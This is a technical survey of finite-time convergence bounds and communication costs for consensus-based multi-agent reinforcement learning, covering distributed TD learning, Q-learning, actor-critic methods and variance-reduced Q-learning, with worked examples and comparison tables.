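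The older theory was written for networks that nobody could redesign, such as those of short-range radios. In most work on neural networks, any machine can send to any other and the operator chooses the links, so slow networks are easy to avoid. If 16 replicas form random pairs and average fully, each round reduces the expected squared disagreement to 47% of its previous value. On a fixed ring with weights of 1/3, the slowest pattern keeps 90% of its squared disagreement each round. Sensors along a pipeline cannot choose their links freely. For example, they could not follow the schedule for eight agents, because it needs links that span four places.

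The resemblance is closer where physical connections restrict the operator, as in the server with eight processors, but the operator can still rearrange the data. Hospitals that cannot share their records, or phones that each store one person's photographs, have to train on the data they have. Neglia and colleagues warn against extending their results to such cases, because the weak effect of the network depends on participants having similar data. Agents that learn from private rewards face a similar problem, since shuffling data cannot make their rewards alike.

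## How fast consensus-based learners converge, 2019 to 2026

The convergence proofs from 2012 and 2018 establish that the estimates converge with probability one, but they don't bound the error after a finite number of steps, so they cannot show how much a network slows down agents with private rewards. Errors of 1/k and 1/ln k after k steps both approach zero as k grows, but after a million steps the first is 0.000001 and the second is about 0.07. From 2019 onwards, researchers derived error bounds that hold after a given number of steps.

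### Two errors in distributed TD learning

Doan, Maguluri and Romberg (2019), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Distributed TD(0) with Linear Function Approximation*, studied the simplest case. The policy is fixed, all agents see the same states and use the same features φ, and agent i updates its critic by

ω_i(k+1) = Σ_j w_ij ω_j(k) + α δ_i φ(s), with δ_i = r_i + γ φ(s′)ᵀω_i(k) − φ(s)ᵀω_i(k).

This is the distributed subgradient method with a TD update in place of the subgradient step. If ω* is the point a central TD learner would reach and ω̄ is the average of the agents' parameters, agent i's error has two parts:

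ω_i − ω* = (ω_i − ω̄) + (ω̄ − ω*).

The first part, disagreement, shrinks by a factor of λ with each averaging step, as in the subgradient proof, while each TD update adds an amount proportional to α. The disagreement therefore settles at order α/(1 − λ). This argument works only if the updates stay bounded. Doan and colleagues ensure this by projecting the parameters onto a bounded set after every step, although they doubt that the projection is necessary in practice.

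The second part depends on the TD problem. Without the projection, the average of all agents' updates equals the update of a central learner that receives the mean reward, so the network does not affect ω̄.

Suppose the four agents on a path receive rewards of 8, 0, 0 and 0 at every step, and the environment has one state with a single feature equal to 1. With γ = 0.9, the correct value is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. With lazy Metropolis weights and a step size of 0.1, the agents' estimates settle at 22.64, 20.35, 18.87 and 18.14, whose mean is 20. If the mean reward varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 1, the mean estimate keeps fluctuating around 20.

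| Step size | Agent 1's distance from the mean | Typical error of the mean | Steps to cut the mean's initial error a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.64 | 0.71 | 690 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 6,900 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 69,000 |

As the step size α shrinks, disagreement falls in proportion to α but the noise falls only in proportion to √α, so the noise dominates when steps are small enough. The mean also converges slowly, because each step of TD learning removes only a fraction α(1 − γ) of the mean's error. Even with the largest step size in the table, TD learning takes 690 steps for a thousandfold reduction, while plain averaging on this path takes 44.

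### A substitute for the subgradient inequality

The subgradient proof relies on the fact that a step at the right point brings x closer to the minimiser by an amount that depends on the excess of the objective. TD learning has no objective, so Doan and colleagues needed another measure of progress. Let u be the difference between the value estimates under ω and ω* in state s, and u′ the same difference in the next state s′. The expected TD update reduces the squared distance to ω* at a rate proportional to

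E[u²] − γ E[u u′].

If s comes from the stationary distribution of the process, s′ has the same distribution, so u and u′ have the same mean square. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives E[u u′] ≤ E[u²], and the expression above is at least

(1 − γ) E[u²].

The expected TD update therefore always points towards ω*, even though it is not a gradient. The mean squared value error E[u²] replaces the excess f(y) − f(x*), and the rest of the subgradient proof still applies. The argument fails for off-policy data, where s and s′ can have different distributions. This is one reason off-policy methods need other forms of TD learning.

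For agents that start at zero and use a constant step size α, the running average of any agent's parameters after k steps has a mean squared value error of at most about

‖ω*‖² / (α(1 − γ)k) + Cα / ((1 − γ)(1 − λ)),

where C depends on the rewards, the features and the size of the projection set. On a changing B-connected network, a similar factor replaces λ. With steps of 1/√k, the error tends to zero at the order of ln k/√k. These are the rates of the distributed subgradient method, with an additional factor 1/(1 − γ).

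Faster rates are possible if the agents know σ, the smallest singular value of the matrix A = E[φ(s)(φ(s) − γφ(s′))ᵀ]. With step sizes α₀/k, where α₀ > 1/σ, the squared distance from ω* is of order ln k/k. With a constant step size α, the error falls geometrically to a residual level, by a factor per step equal to the larger of 1 − σα and λ. For the four agents with α = 0.1, these values are 0.99 and 0.854, so TD learning limits the rate, whereas on a path of 100 agents the network limits it because λ is 0.99975.

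The constant-step bound also contains a term that does not shrink with α unless all agents start at zero. This term is an artefact of the proof, which uses the full initial disagreement even though that disagreement fades over time. The bounds include the network factor in an error term of order α, although the network affects only the disagreement, whose square is of order α².

### Samples from one trajectory

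Doan and colleagues assume that every sample is drawn independently from the stationary distribution. Agents acting in an environment instead see one continuing trajectory, in which each state depends on the previous one. For example, a process with two states that stays where it is with probability 0.95 at each step is still 74% likely to be in its starting state after seven steps, and this probability takes 38 steps to fall to 51%. A long trajectory of this process needs about 19 times as many samples as independent draws would to estimate an average over states with the same precision.

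Correlation also introduces a bias. With independent samples, the noise in the next update has a mean of zero whatever the current parameters are. When samples come from a trajectory, the current parameters contain information about recent states, which help predict the next one.

*Finite-Time Performance of Distributed Temporal Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) bounds the bias from correlated samples using the mixing time τ, the number of steps after which the process hardly depends on its starting state. The proof compares the current sample with the parameters from τ steps earlier, on which it hardly depends. Since then, the parameters have moved by at most an amount proportional to ατ, where α is the step size, so the bias is at most of order ατ. If the dependence on past states decays geometrically, τ grows only as ln(1/α), so a small step size still makes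 the bias small.

The paper covers TD(λ), a family of methods that carry each TD error back to states visited earlier. Here λ is a setting between 0 and 1, not a singular value. The paper's bounds explain why researchers had found in experiments that λ = 1 gives the best approximation of the values, but λ = 0 works better when the data are very noisy. *Finite-Time Error Bounds for Distributed Linear Stochastic Approximation* (2021) treats distributed TD(λ) as a special case of a more general iteration with correlated samples. In its version, each agent computes the TD error from its newly averaged parameters instead of its old ones.

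### The maximum in Q-learning

Lim and Lee (2024), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Distributed Q-Learning*, derived a finite-time bound for a simpler algorithm than QD-learning, with a single constant step size. After action a in state s, agent i updates

Q_i(s, a) ← Σ_j w_ij Q_j(s, a) + α (r_i + γ max Q_i(s′, a′) − Q_i(s, a)),

and averages every other entry of its table with its neighbours' entries. Agents therefore send whole tables at every step, while in QD-learning they send one entry. The step size must not exceed the smallest weight any agent gives itself, which is at least 1/2 with lazy Metropolis weights. For samples from one trajectory, it must also be at most 1/(2τ), where τ is the mixing time. Neither limit depends on the spectral gap.

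The agents' disagreement behaves as it does in TD learning, but their mean table no longer follows the central update, because the average of the agents' maxima generally differs from the maximum of the mean table. The minimum in QD-learning creates the same kind of difference. Lim and Lee treat the difference as an additional error. Changing every entry of a table by at most c changes its maximum by at most c, so a bound on the disagreement also bounds this error.

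A second difficulty exists even for a single agent. In TD learning, the expected update is always the same linear function of the parameters. In Q-learning, the linear function changes whenever a different action becomes the best in some state. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) handles this by enclosing the Q-values between two simpler processes, and Lim and Lee adapt the method to a network:

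- The lower process always uses the action that is best under the true Q-values. The maximum is at least as large as the value of any particular action, so this process never overtakes the real one. It is also linear, which makes it easy to bound.
- The upper process uses the action that currently looks best, and measures how far its estimated value is from its true value. It still switches between linear functions.

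The noise and the disagreement enter both processes in the same way, so subtracting the lower process from the upper one cancels them. The difference is easier to bound than the upper process.

For samples from one trajectory, the expected error settles at a sum of two terms. The first is proportional to √α and comes from noise, and the second is proportional to α/(1 − λ) and comes from the network. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes a number of steps of the order of the larger of

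t / (ε² (1 − γ)⁶) and 1 / (ε (1 − γ)⁴ (1 − λ)),

where t is a mixing time and both expressions leave out factors for the number of state-action pairs and how often they occur. Lim and Lee print the smaller of the two, but both error terms have to be small, so the larger one decides. For small ε this is the first, which does not contain the spectral gap.

For a problem of the size that Kar and colleagues simulated, with four state-action pairs, γ = 0.7 and 40 agents on a ring, the noise term requires 220 million steps to reach an error of 0.01, and the network term requires 16 million. These figures ignore constants and logarithms, and they assume independent samples, equally frequent state-action pairs, rewards of at most 1 and lazy Metropolis weights. The network term is larger only for errors above about 0.14.

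These numbers reflect the proof more than the algorithm's actual speed. The best analysis of single-agent Q-learning gives about 5 million steps for the same problem, so the noise term is probably far too large. The number of state-action pairs is a more fundamental obstacle when agents choose their own actions. If each agent has two actions and all joint actions are equally common, each additional agent multiplies the noise term by four.

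The result's main advantage is its weak assumptions. According to Lim and Lee, a 2020 analysis by Heredia and colleagues required the rarest state-action pair to occur more than γ² times as often as the most common one. With γ = 0.9, the rarest pair must occur more than 81% as often, which few policies achieve.

### Fewer rounds of messages for actor-critic methods

In actor-critic learning, an error in the critic misdirects the actor, and every change in the policy makes the critic out of date. The 2018 algorithms handled this with step sizes that shrink at different rates, and exchanged messages after every sample. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Sample and Communication-Efficient Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithms*, kept the step sizes constant and relied on minibatches and repeated averaging. One update of the policy goes as follows:

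1. The agents improve their critics with several distributed TD steps. Each step uses the average TD update over a minibatch of consecutive samples.
2. They average their critics for several more rounds without learning, which removes most of the remaining disagreement.
3. They collect another minibatch. Each agent multiplies each of its rewards by a random factor close to 1, and the network averages these noisy rewards over several rounds.
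4. Each agent computes TD errors from the averaged rewards and its own critic, and uses their products with ∇ log π_i to update its policy.

Agents need neither a reward model nor each other's actions. The method needs on the order of ln(1/ε)/ε² samples to bring the expected squared gradient of the team's return below ε, the same order as the best central actor-critic method, and only ln(1/ε)/ε rounds of messages. Ignoring constants, ε = 0.01 means 100 policy updates, minibatches of 100 samples, and about five repetitions of each inner step, for a total of 60,000 samples and 1,500 rounds of messages. If the agents communicated after every sample, they would need 60,000 rounds.

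The guarantee holds only down to an error level set by how well linear features can represent the values. The stated orders also treat the network as fixed, but each phase of pure averaging takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to 1/(1 − λ). On a path of 100 agents, reducing disagreement a thousandfold takes 28,000 rounds for every policy update. The orders count rounds rather than data. In step 3, an agent sends one number per sample in every round, so larger minibatches do not reduce the total reward data sent.

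The random factors also only partly protect rewards. An agent whose reward is zero sends exactly zero, and if the same situation recurs, a neighbour can average out the noise.

In simulations with six agents on a ring, larger minibatches led to higher returns for the same number of samples and of messages. The 2018 algorithm with a reward model barely improved. It did better with minibatches of 100, but still worse than the new method at the same minibatch size. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the reward models, whose average error was over 100%, compared with at most 0.01% for the averaged noisy rewards.

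A small gradient does not guarantee a good policy. Chen and colleagues therefore also analysed a natural actor-critic method, which takes into account how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix

F = E[ψψᵀ], where ψ = ∇ log π(a | s) for the whole team.

F contains products of different agents' parts of ψ, so no agent can invert it alone. But multiplying F by a vector h requires only one shared number per sample, ψᵀh, a sum of one term from each agent. The agents can find this sum by averaging and then solve for the natural gradient iteratively. The expected return comes within ε of the best possible after on the order of ln(1/ε)/ε³ samples, again up to approximation errors. The number of rounds is of the same order as before.

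### Neural networks and global optimality

These theorems assume linear critics. In *Finite-Time Global Optimality Convergence in Deep Neural Actor-Critic Methods* (2025), Zhang, Oh and colleagues proved a bound for deep-network actors and critics. Each agent trains its critic alone for K steps, and the agents then average the parameters over many rounds. They also average their TD errors before each policy update.

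Even perfect averaging leaves an error here, because a network with averaged parameters does not compute the average of the original networks' outputs. The proof compares the averaged network with a hypothetical critic that learns from the mean reward. All critics must start from the same weights and stay close to them, where a very wide network is almost linear in its parameters.

After T policy updates, the expected return falls short of the optimum by an amount of order 1/T, plus errors from the limited capacity of the networks, finite minibatches, the K critic steps, and incomplete averaging. Apart from the capacity errors, reaching a gap of ε requires on the order of n²/ε³ samples and ln(n^1.5/ε)/ε rounds.

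The step from small gradients to global optimality relies mainly on two assumptions. Every eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix must be at least some positive constant, and the gradients of log π must be able to represent the advantage function almost exactly. Together these imply that any policy with a small gradient is nearly optimal, so the analysis in effect assumes that there are no poor local optima.

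The first assumption conflicts with the paper's architecture. The actors use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, so doubling all the weights in one layer and halving those in the next leaves the policy unchanged. Because this rescaling has no effect on the policy, the Fisher matrix has an eigenvalue of zero. A weaker condition might be enough, but the theorem does not use one.

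The constants are also large. One of the remaining errors shrinks with the width m of the networks only as m^(−1/24), so halving it by width alone would take 17 million times as many units per layer. The bound on incomplete averaging contains the factor

1 − η^(n−1)

per round, where η is the smallest positive weight. With ten agents on a path and η = 1/3, this guarantees that disagreement halves in about 13,600 rounds, while the actual number is 21. The bound thus has the same exponential dependence on n as the early proofs for averaging, and the logarithm in the stated number of rounds hides it.

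In a small navigation task, agents that used averaged TD errors learned steadily, while the rewards of agents that used Q-values fell. Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to several language models, each with its own reward model, and every language model's reward rose during training. Neither experiment tested whether the policies were globally optimal.

### TD tracking over one-way links

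All these methods use doubly stochastic weights. Yang, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Distributed TD Tracking with Linear Function Approximation over Directed Communication Networks*, do without them by applying push-pull to TD learning. In May 2026 they proposed the updates

ω(k+1) = R (ω(k) + α y(k)),

y(k+1) = C (y(k) + q(k+1) − q(k)).

R and C are the row-stochastic and column-stochastic matrices of push-pull, and the trackers y now follow the agents' TD updates instead of gradients. These updates are noisy, and each agent therefore tracks a smoothed version q. It computes the TD update from a new sample twice, once with its old parameters and once with its new ones, and sets

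q(k+1) = (1 − β)(q(k) + new − old) + β new.

The reward is the same in both calculations, so it cancels in the difference between them. Reward noise enters q only through the last term. Since β shrinks in proportion to α, the noise in q fades over time.

With a shrinking step size, the mean squared error after T steps is of order 1/T, as in single-agent TD learning. This holds for independent samples, and also for samples from a single trajectory if the agents project their parameters onto a bounded set. With a constant step size α, the error falls geometrically to a level proportional to α. According to Yang and colleagues, an earlier push-sum method by Lin and colleagues also had a finite-time bound that tends to zero on one-way networks, but not at the 1/T rate.

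The network must be fixed and, as in push-pull, have a common root, an agent that can reach all the others through R and be reached by all of them through C. The rate has no simple dependence on the network. Its constants contain the gaps of R and C and a factor for converting between measures of distance, and the paper does not bound this factor in terms of n.

The guarantees in the table below measure different errors, so their rates are not directly comparable. For example, a squared gradient of 0.01 does not by itself indicate how far the return is from the best return.

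| Method | Data | Network | Rate | Dependence on the spectral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed TD(0) | Independent samples | Two-way links, B-connected | Squared parameter error of order ln k/k | 1/(1 − λ), or a similar factor if the network changes |
| Distributed Q-learning | One trajectory | Fixed, two-way links | Error ε after the larger of order 1/ε² and 1/(ε(1 − λ)) steps | Only in the second term |
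| Actor-critic with minibatches | One trajectory | Fixed, doubly stochastic W | Squared gradient ε after ln(1/ε)/ε² samples and ln(1/ε)/ε rounds | Rounds grow as about 1/(1 − λ) |
| Natural actor-critic | One trajectory | Fixed, doubly stochastic W | Return within ε after ln(1/ε)/ε³ samples and ln(1/ε)/ε rounds | Rounds grow as about 1/(1 − λ) |
| Deep actor-critic | One trajectory | Fixed, doubly stochastic W | Return within order 1/T, plus remaining errors | Uses η^(n−1) instead of the gap |
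| TD tracking | Independent samples, or one trajectory with projection | Fixed, one-way links, common root | Squared parameter error of order 1/T | Gaps of both R and C, no simple formula |

None of these rates improves as the number of agents grows. A linear speedup requires agents whose samples differ, but these agents all act in one environment and see the same transitions. Each additional agent therefore adds another reward to the average but no new data about how the environment behaves.

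## How much communication learning needs, 2021 to 2026

Agents that average after every sample need a million rounds of messages to process a million samples, and the bounds for these methods don't guarantee faster learning. From 2021, researchers studied how few rounds are enough and when a larger team learns faster. Their benchmark is a linear speedup, where each of n agents needs about 1/n as many samples as one agent learning alone. If one agent needs 100,000 samples, each of 20 agents would need about 5,000.

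### One average at the end

In *Distributed TD(0) with Almost No Communication*, Liu and Olshevsky (2022) proposed that agents evaluating a fixed policy communicate only after learning. Each agent runs TD(0), the basic form of TD learning, on its own rewards for T steps. The agents then average their parameters once.

If the agents share one environment, agent i's update without any averaging is

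ω_i(k+1) = ω_i(k) + α φ(s) [r_i + (γ φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀ ω_i(k)].

All agents see the same states and use the same features and step sizes, so only the rewards and the current parameters differ between them. Adding up the n updates and dividing by n gives

ω̄(k+1) = ω̄(k) + α φ(s) [r̄ + (γ φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀ ω̄(k)],

where r̄ is the average reward. This is the update of a central learner that sees every reward. It holds exactly at every step, although no agent has sent a message. The reason is that the TD update is affine, meaning a linear function of the parameters plus a constant, and the linear part is the same for every agent.

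In the earlier example, four agents on a path have rewards of 8, 0, 0 and 0, with one state, γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1. If they learn alone, agent 1's value approaches 80 and the others stay at 0. After two steps agent 1's value is 1.592, so the mean is 0.398, the same as for a central learner given the mean reward of 2. After about 760 steps the mean is within 0.01 of the correct value, 20, and 56 rounds of averaging are then enough to bring every agent within 0.01 of that mean. If the agents instead average at every step, they exchange messages 760 times and agent 1 still ends up 2.64 above the mean.

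The guarantees for a single TD learner apply unchanged to the average. With independent samples and suitably decreasing step sizes, the average's expected squared distance from the central solution is of order 1/T, with no dependence on the number of agents or the spectral gap. The earlier bounds for averaging at every step did not rule out the possibility that a team learns more slowly than one agent.

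No method can guarantee that a team will learn faster than a single agent in every shared environment, because some of these environments are single-agent problems, in which only one agent affects the state and receives rewards.

The final average can have an error proportional to a power of 1/T, so the agents need on the order of ln T rounds, with a constant that depends on the network. On a path of 100 agents, reducing disagreement a millionfold takes about 56,000 rounds with lazy Metropolis weights and about 11,000 with Olshevsky's momentum rule. If T is a million, averaging at every step takes a million rounds. In a shorter version of the paper, Liu and Olshevsky (2023) add that agents with one-way links can use push-sum for the final average, although it was not known whether any version of push-sum converges in time polynomial in n.

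If agents wait until the end to average, none of them has a useful estimate before then. Hairi, Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Sample and Communication Efficient Fully Decentralized MARL Policy Evaluation*, studied a compromise in which agents with different rewards take many TD steps between rounds of averaging. The agents evaluate a fixed policy by its average reward per step, without a discount factor. Their concern was "agent drift", in which each critic moves towards the values of its own agent's rewards. They prove that reaching an error of ε takes on the order of ln²(1/ε)/ε samples and ln(1/ε)/√ε rounds. For ε = 0.0001, ignoring constants, that is about 850,000 samples and 920 rounds. Methods that process samples in large batches need about as many rounds but, in this setting, more samples.

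Drift affects the individual agents' estimates but cancels in their mean, by the same calculation as before, so a team that needs only a final answer could still average once, at the end. The intermediate rounds are useful if agents have to act on their estimates before then.

### Agents with their own copies of the process

A linear speedup is possible if each agent has its own copy of the same process, such as a simulator on its own machine. All copies have the same policy and reward function, but their random transitions are independent. Each agent could find the solution alone, so the only reason to communicate is to find it sooner.

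Let e_i be agent i's error after T steps. The agents have not communicated, so their errors are independent. If they all start alike, the average error ē satisfies

E‖ē‖² = (1/n) E‖e_1‖² + (1 − 1/n) ‖E e_1‖².

The first term is a single agent's expected squared error divided by n. The second comes from systematic error, which averaging cannot remove because all agents share it. Tian, Paschalidis and Olshevsky (2024), in *One-Shot Averaging for Distributed TD(λ) Under Markov Sampling*, base their proof on this observation. They show that, with step sizes proportional to 1/k, a single agent's squared error is of order 1/T, up to logarithms, while the squared systematic error is of order 1/T². The systematic error shrinks faster because the update is linear, so noise in the parameters does not affect their expected path.

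The speedup therefore appears only once T is much larger than n. With 100 agents and equal constants, the two terms are about the same size after 100 steps per agent, and the systematic term is 1% of the other after 10,000.

Liu and Olshevsky proved the linear speedup for TD(0) with independent samples. Tian and colleagues extended it to TD(λ) and to samples from one continuing trajectory per agent, without projecting the parameters onto a bounded set. Earlier methods with a linear speedup, except Liu and Olshevsky's, needed at least n rounds of averaging.

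With a constant step size α, there is a limit to how many agents are useful. Liu and Olshevsky's bound on the remaining error contains the terms

ασ²/n + 8α²σ²/(1 − γ),

where σ² measures the noise in the TD error. For γ = 0.9 and α = 0.001, the terms are equal at 12.5 agents, and a much larger team would hardly improve the guarantee. In experiments on classic control problems and a grid world, they increased n in proportion to 1/α, and the variance of the result fell in proportion to α² instead of α, as the bound predicts.

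They also compared one-time averaging with three methods that communicate at every step, using 100 agents on a random graph. The TD errors were almost identical. Averaging is fast on such graphs, so the comparison provides little evidence about networks where averaging is slow and one-time averaging should save the most communication.

### Maxima and moving policies

Averaging the agents' Q-values once at the end is not enough for Q-learning, because the maximum is not linear. Suppose the four agents choose between a joint action that earns them 8, 0, 0 and 0 and one that earns each of them 3. If every agent runs Q-learning on its own rewards, agent 1 learns values of 80 and 75 for the two actions, and the others learn 27 and 30. The averages are 40.25 and 41.25, but the correct values for the team are 29 and 30. The averages are too high because each agent learns its values as if the team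 will always choose the action that is best for that agent, and no single policy can do this for all four. The averages still rank the two actions correctly here, but with several states the overestimate can differ from state to state and lead the team to a wrong choice.

Agents with identical rewards and separate copies of the process have a related problem. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each agent's estimate of each action is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher of an agent's two estimates is 1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.5. Averaging these maxima across 100 agents still gives about 0.5, whereas averaging the estimates for each action first and then taking the maximum gives about 0.06. The agents therefore have to average while they learn, before they have repeatedly taken maxima of noisy estimates.

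Salgia and Chi (2024), in *The Sample-Communication Complexity Trade-off in Federated Q-Learning*, study agents that update their own Q-tables while a central server occasionally replaces all the tables with their exact average. They prove that such methods gain nothing from additional agents unless the number of averaging rounds is at least of order 1/(1 − γ), up to logarithmic factors, where γ is the discount factor. The value of 1/(1 − γ) is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The bound holds for γ ≥ 5/6 and for two common types of step size.

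They also designed Fed-DVR-Q, a method that achieves a linear speedup with about this many rounds, so the bound is tight, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. When they increased the number of agents from 5 to 25 in a test with three states and two actions, the number of samples each agent needed fell in inverse proportion, while its communication stayed the same.

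Actors need averages during learning because the cancellation in TD learning requires a policy that does not depend on the critics, and an actor changes the policy according to its critic. With the two joint actions above, agent 1's private critic would push its policy towards the action that rewards only agent 1. Averaging the critics afterwards cannot undo those policy changes or alter the samples the agents collected under the resulting policies. In an actor-critic method, the agents therefore have to share information about rewards before each policy update, or at least often enough that the actors follow the team's values.

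Repeated averaging can still produce a speedup for agents with separate data. *Collaborative Yet Personalized Policy Training* (May 2026) gives a bound of order 1/√(Tn) on how far such agents are from a stationary policy. The paper obtains this rate by letting the length of each agent's local rollouts grow as n², so part of the gain comes from the longer rollouts.

### Variance-reduced diffused Q-learning

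*Variance-Reduced Q-Learning over Static and Time-Varying Networks* (Maity, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) extended linear speedup with few messages to networks without a server. Ordinary Q-learning updates its table of action values after every sample, and each update is noisy. The paper's method, variance-reduced diffused Q-learning (VRDQ), makes a few accurate updates instead, and agents communicate only to prepare them.

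The method uses the Bellman operator F, which turns one Q-table into another:

(FQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, p is their probability, and the maximum runs over the actions a′. The correct table is the only one that F leaves unchanged. The agents do not know p, so they have to estimate F from samples.

Each agent can draw T samples of the next state for every state-action pair. It divides them into K epochs of H samples each. One epoch goes as follows:

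1. Agent i draws H next states for every pair and counts how often each one occurs. The frequencies replace p in the formula and give the agent's own estimate F_i of the operator.
2. While it is sampling, the agent also applies its estimate of F from the previous epoch to its current table Q_i. It then averages the result with its neighbours for L rounds, using the mixing matrix W. Call the outcome D_i.
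3. At the end of the epoch, it updates its table once: Q_i ← (1 − α) Q_i + α D_i.

In the first epoch there is no earlier estimate, so the agents average zeros.

The delay of one epoch keeps the estimates unbiased. The tables in step 2 do not depend on the samples used to estimate the operator that the agents apply to them, so errors in the estimated frequencies are as likely to raise an entry as to lower it. Averaging over n agents with H samples each reduces the noise to order 1/√(nH). The agents still take the maximum over imperfect tables, but these already contain information averaged across the whole network. The tables also nearly agree, so the mean of the agents' maxima is close to the maximum of their mean table.

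The convergence proof relies on the fact that F brings any two tables closer together by a factor of at least γ, measured by their largest difference. If the error is the largest difference between the mean table and the correct one, then

new error ≤ (1 − α(1 − γ)) × old error + αΔ.

Here Δ contains the sampling noise, of order 1/((1 − γ)√(nH)), and the disagreement left after L rounds, of order nρᴸ/(1 − γ). Each round of averaging reduces the disagreement by a factor of ρ, which equals λ when W is symmetric. The initial error decays geometrically, and the remaining error is at most Δ/(1 − γ).

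Maity and colleagues choose K of order ln(nT)/(1 − γ) and make L just large enough for the disagreement to be no larger than the noise. With high probability, every agent's error is then of order

1 / ((1 − γ)^2.5 √(nT)),

up to logarithms. An error of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/(nε²) samples per agent and state-action pair, which is a linear speedup. The dependence on γ is worse than for the server-based method of Salgia and Chi, whose guarantee requires about 100 times fewer samples when γ is 0.9.

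The agents communicate for KL rounds, and both K and L grow logarithmically, so the total is of order ln²(nT). The number of epochs grows as 1/(1 − γ), as does the minimum number of exact averages in the server model. The extra factor L is the number of rounds the agents need to compute each average through their neighbours.

The shape of the network affects only L, the number of communication rounds per epoch. Suppose 100 agents with γ = 0.9 draw a million samples per pair. Ignoring constants, they need about 184 epochs. On a complete graph with lazy Metropolis weights, L is about 18, so there are about 3,300 rounds in total instead of a million. On a path, L is about 51,000, but an epoch lasts only about 5,400 steps. The guarantee applies only if the L rounds fit into an epoch, which takes about 12 million samples per pair on the path and about 1,700 on the complete graph. Once T is large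 enough, the error bound is the same for both networks.

The result also covers networks that change over time, as long as the weights are doubly stochastic and each block of B steps reduces disagreement by at least a fixed factor. On these networks, the agents average for a multiple of B steps in each epoch.

Maity and colleagues simulated VRDQ on a grid world with 10 states, five actions and γ = 0.9, with each agent drawing 100,000 samples per state-action pair. Larger teams reached a lower error. With 100 agents and sufficiently long epochs, the shape of the network did not affect the speed of convergence. They did not compare VRDQ with other methods in these simulations.

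The assumptions are restrictive. VRDQ keeps a full table, and its agents must be able to sample the outcome of any action in any state at any time, which usually requires a simulator. The theorem also assumes all agents have the same rewards. Agents with different rewards might still learn the team's values, because step 2 averages the rewards along with everything else, but Maity and colleagues do not prove this. If the agents act in one shared environment, their samples are the same and the speedup disappears.

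A simpler option for problems this small is for the agents to average their estimated transition probabilities once, after all T samples, and then each compute the Q-table alone. The probabilities are frequencies, so averaging them involves no maximum. The messages would be longer, with 500 numbers instead of 50 in the grid world, but the agents would average once instead of in every epoch. Salgia and Chi's lower bound covers only methods that average Q-tables, so it does not rule this out. VRDQ has the advantage when there are more states than epochs and most transitions are possible, because a table of transition probabilities is then too large to send.

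Other work replaces the table with linear features but needs a central server. *Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) bounds the number of rounds for n agents that explore for T episodes of H steps each. With d features and a suitable rule for when to communicate, the bound is about

1 + 2nd + dH log₂(1 + nT/d).

For 20 agents, 10 features, 10 steps per episode and a million episodes, this is about 2,500 rounds.

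### Sharing critics, rewards or updates

The information agents should exchange depends on what they lack. In a shared environment with private rewards, they all see the same transitions and lack only the average reward. Agents with separate copies of one process have the same reward function but observe different transitions, so sending rewards would be pointless. They have to send something that reflects their transitions, such as value parameters or VRDQ's estimated updates.

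Agents with private rewards can share either the rewards or the critics they learn from them. A reward is one number per sample, while a critic has d parameters however many samples it has learned from. If agents collect m samples before each policy update and average for the same number of rounds either way, sharing rewards takes fewer numbers when m is smaller than d. For a fixed policy and linear features, sharing critics takes much less communication, because agents only need to average them once, at the end. Sharing rewards works better with neural networks, which can have many thousands of parameters, and averaging these does not average the value estimates. But agents may want to keep their rewards private, so Chen and colleagues added noise to them.

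The agents in *Consensus-based Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Random Access Network Optimization* (Oh, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) share their rewards but not their actors or critics. They are wireless devices that use the same channel and lose their packets if two transmit at once. Each device decides whether to transmit or wait, and its reward is lower the longer it has gone without a successful transmission and the more packets it has in its queue. Before each learning step, the devices average their rewards with their neighbours over several rounds, and each device uses the result to update its own actor and critic.

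By their analysis, agents that share rewards send on the order of 1/ε² numbers to reach a critic error of ε, while agents that share critics with d parameters send on the order of d ln(1/ε). With 1,000 parameters and ε = 0.1, sharing rewards takes about 100 numbers and sharing critics takes about 2,300. At ε = 0.01, sharing rewards takes more, about 10,000 numbers compared with 4,600.

Sharing rewards probably takes less communication than this. The analysis requires on the order of 1/ε rounds per sample because it assumes that errors in the averaged reward grow with every learning step, whereas TD learning normally limits their effect. In the one-state example with γ = 0.9, a reward that is always wrong by 0.001 changes the value by 0.01. If this holds more generally, ln(1/ε) rounds per sample would be enough, and sharing rewards would take about 460 numbers at ε = 0.01.

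Oh and colleagues simulated four devices, with three rounds of averaging per learning step. The table gives averages over 20 runs. The last column is the difference between the highest and lowest device throughput, as a share of the highest.

| Method | Total throughput (Mb/s) | Delay (ms) | Gap between devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probability of transmitting | 39.8 | 1.18 | 64% |
| Random wait, with a range that doubles after collisions | 45.6 | 1.24 | 77% |
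| Random wait, with a fixed range | 50.0 | 0.95 | 59% |
| Learning with a central critic | 58.1 | 0.78 | 14% |
| Learning with averaged rewards | 57.7 | 0.78 | 14% |

Averaging rewards worked about as well as a central critic and took fewer training episodes to converge. The simulations did not include devices that share critics or devices that learn without communicating, so they do not show which information is best to share, or whether the devices needed to share any. The devices may have needed to share little in this task, because each one can hear the receiver acknowledge every successful transmission and so knows how long the others have been waiting. The only part of the others' rewards it cannot work out is the length of their queues.
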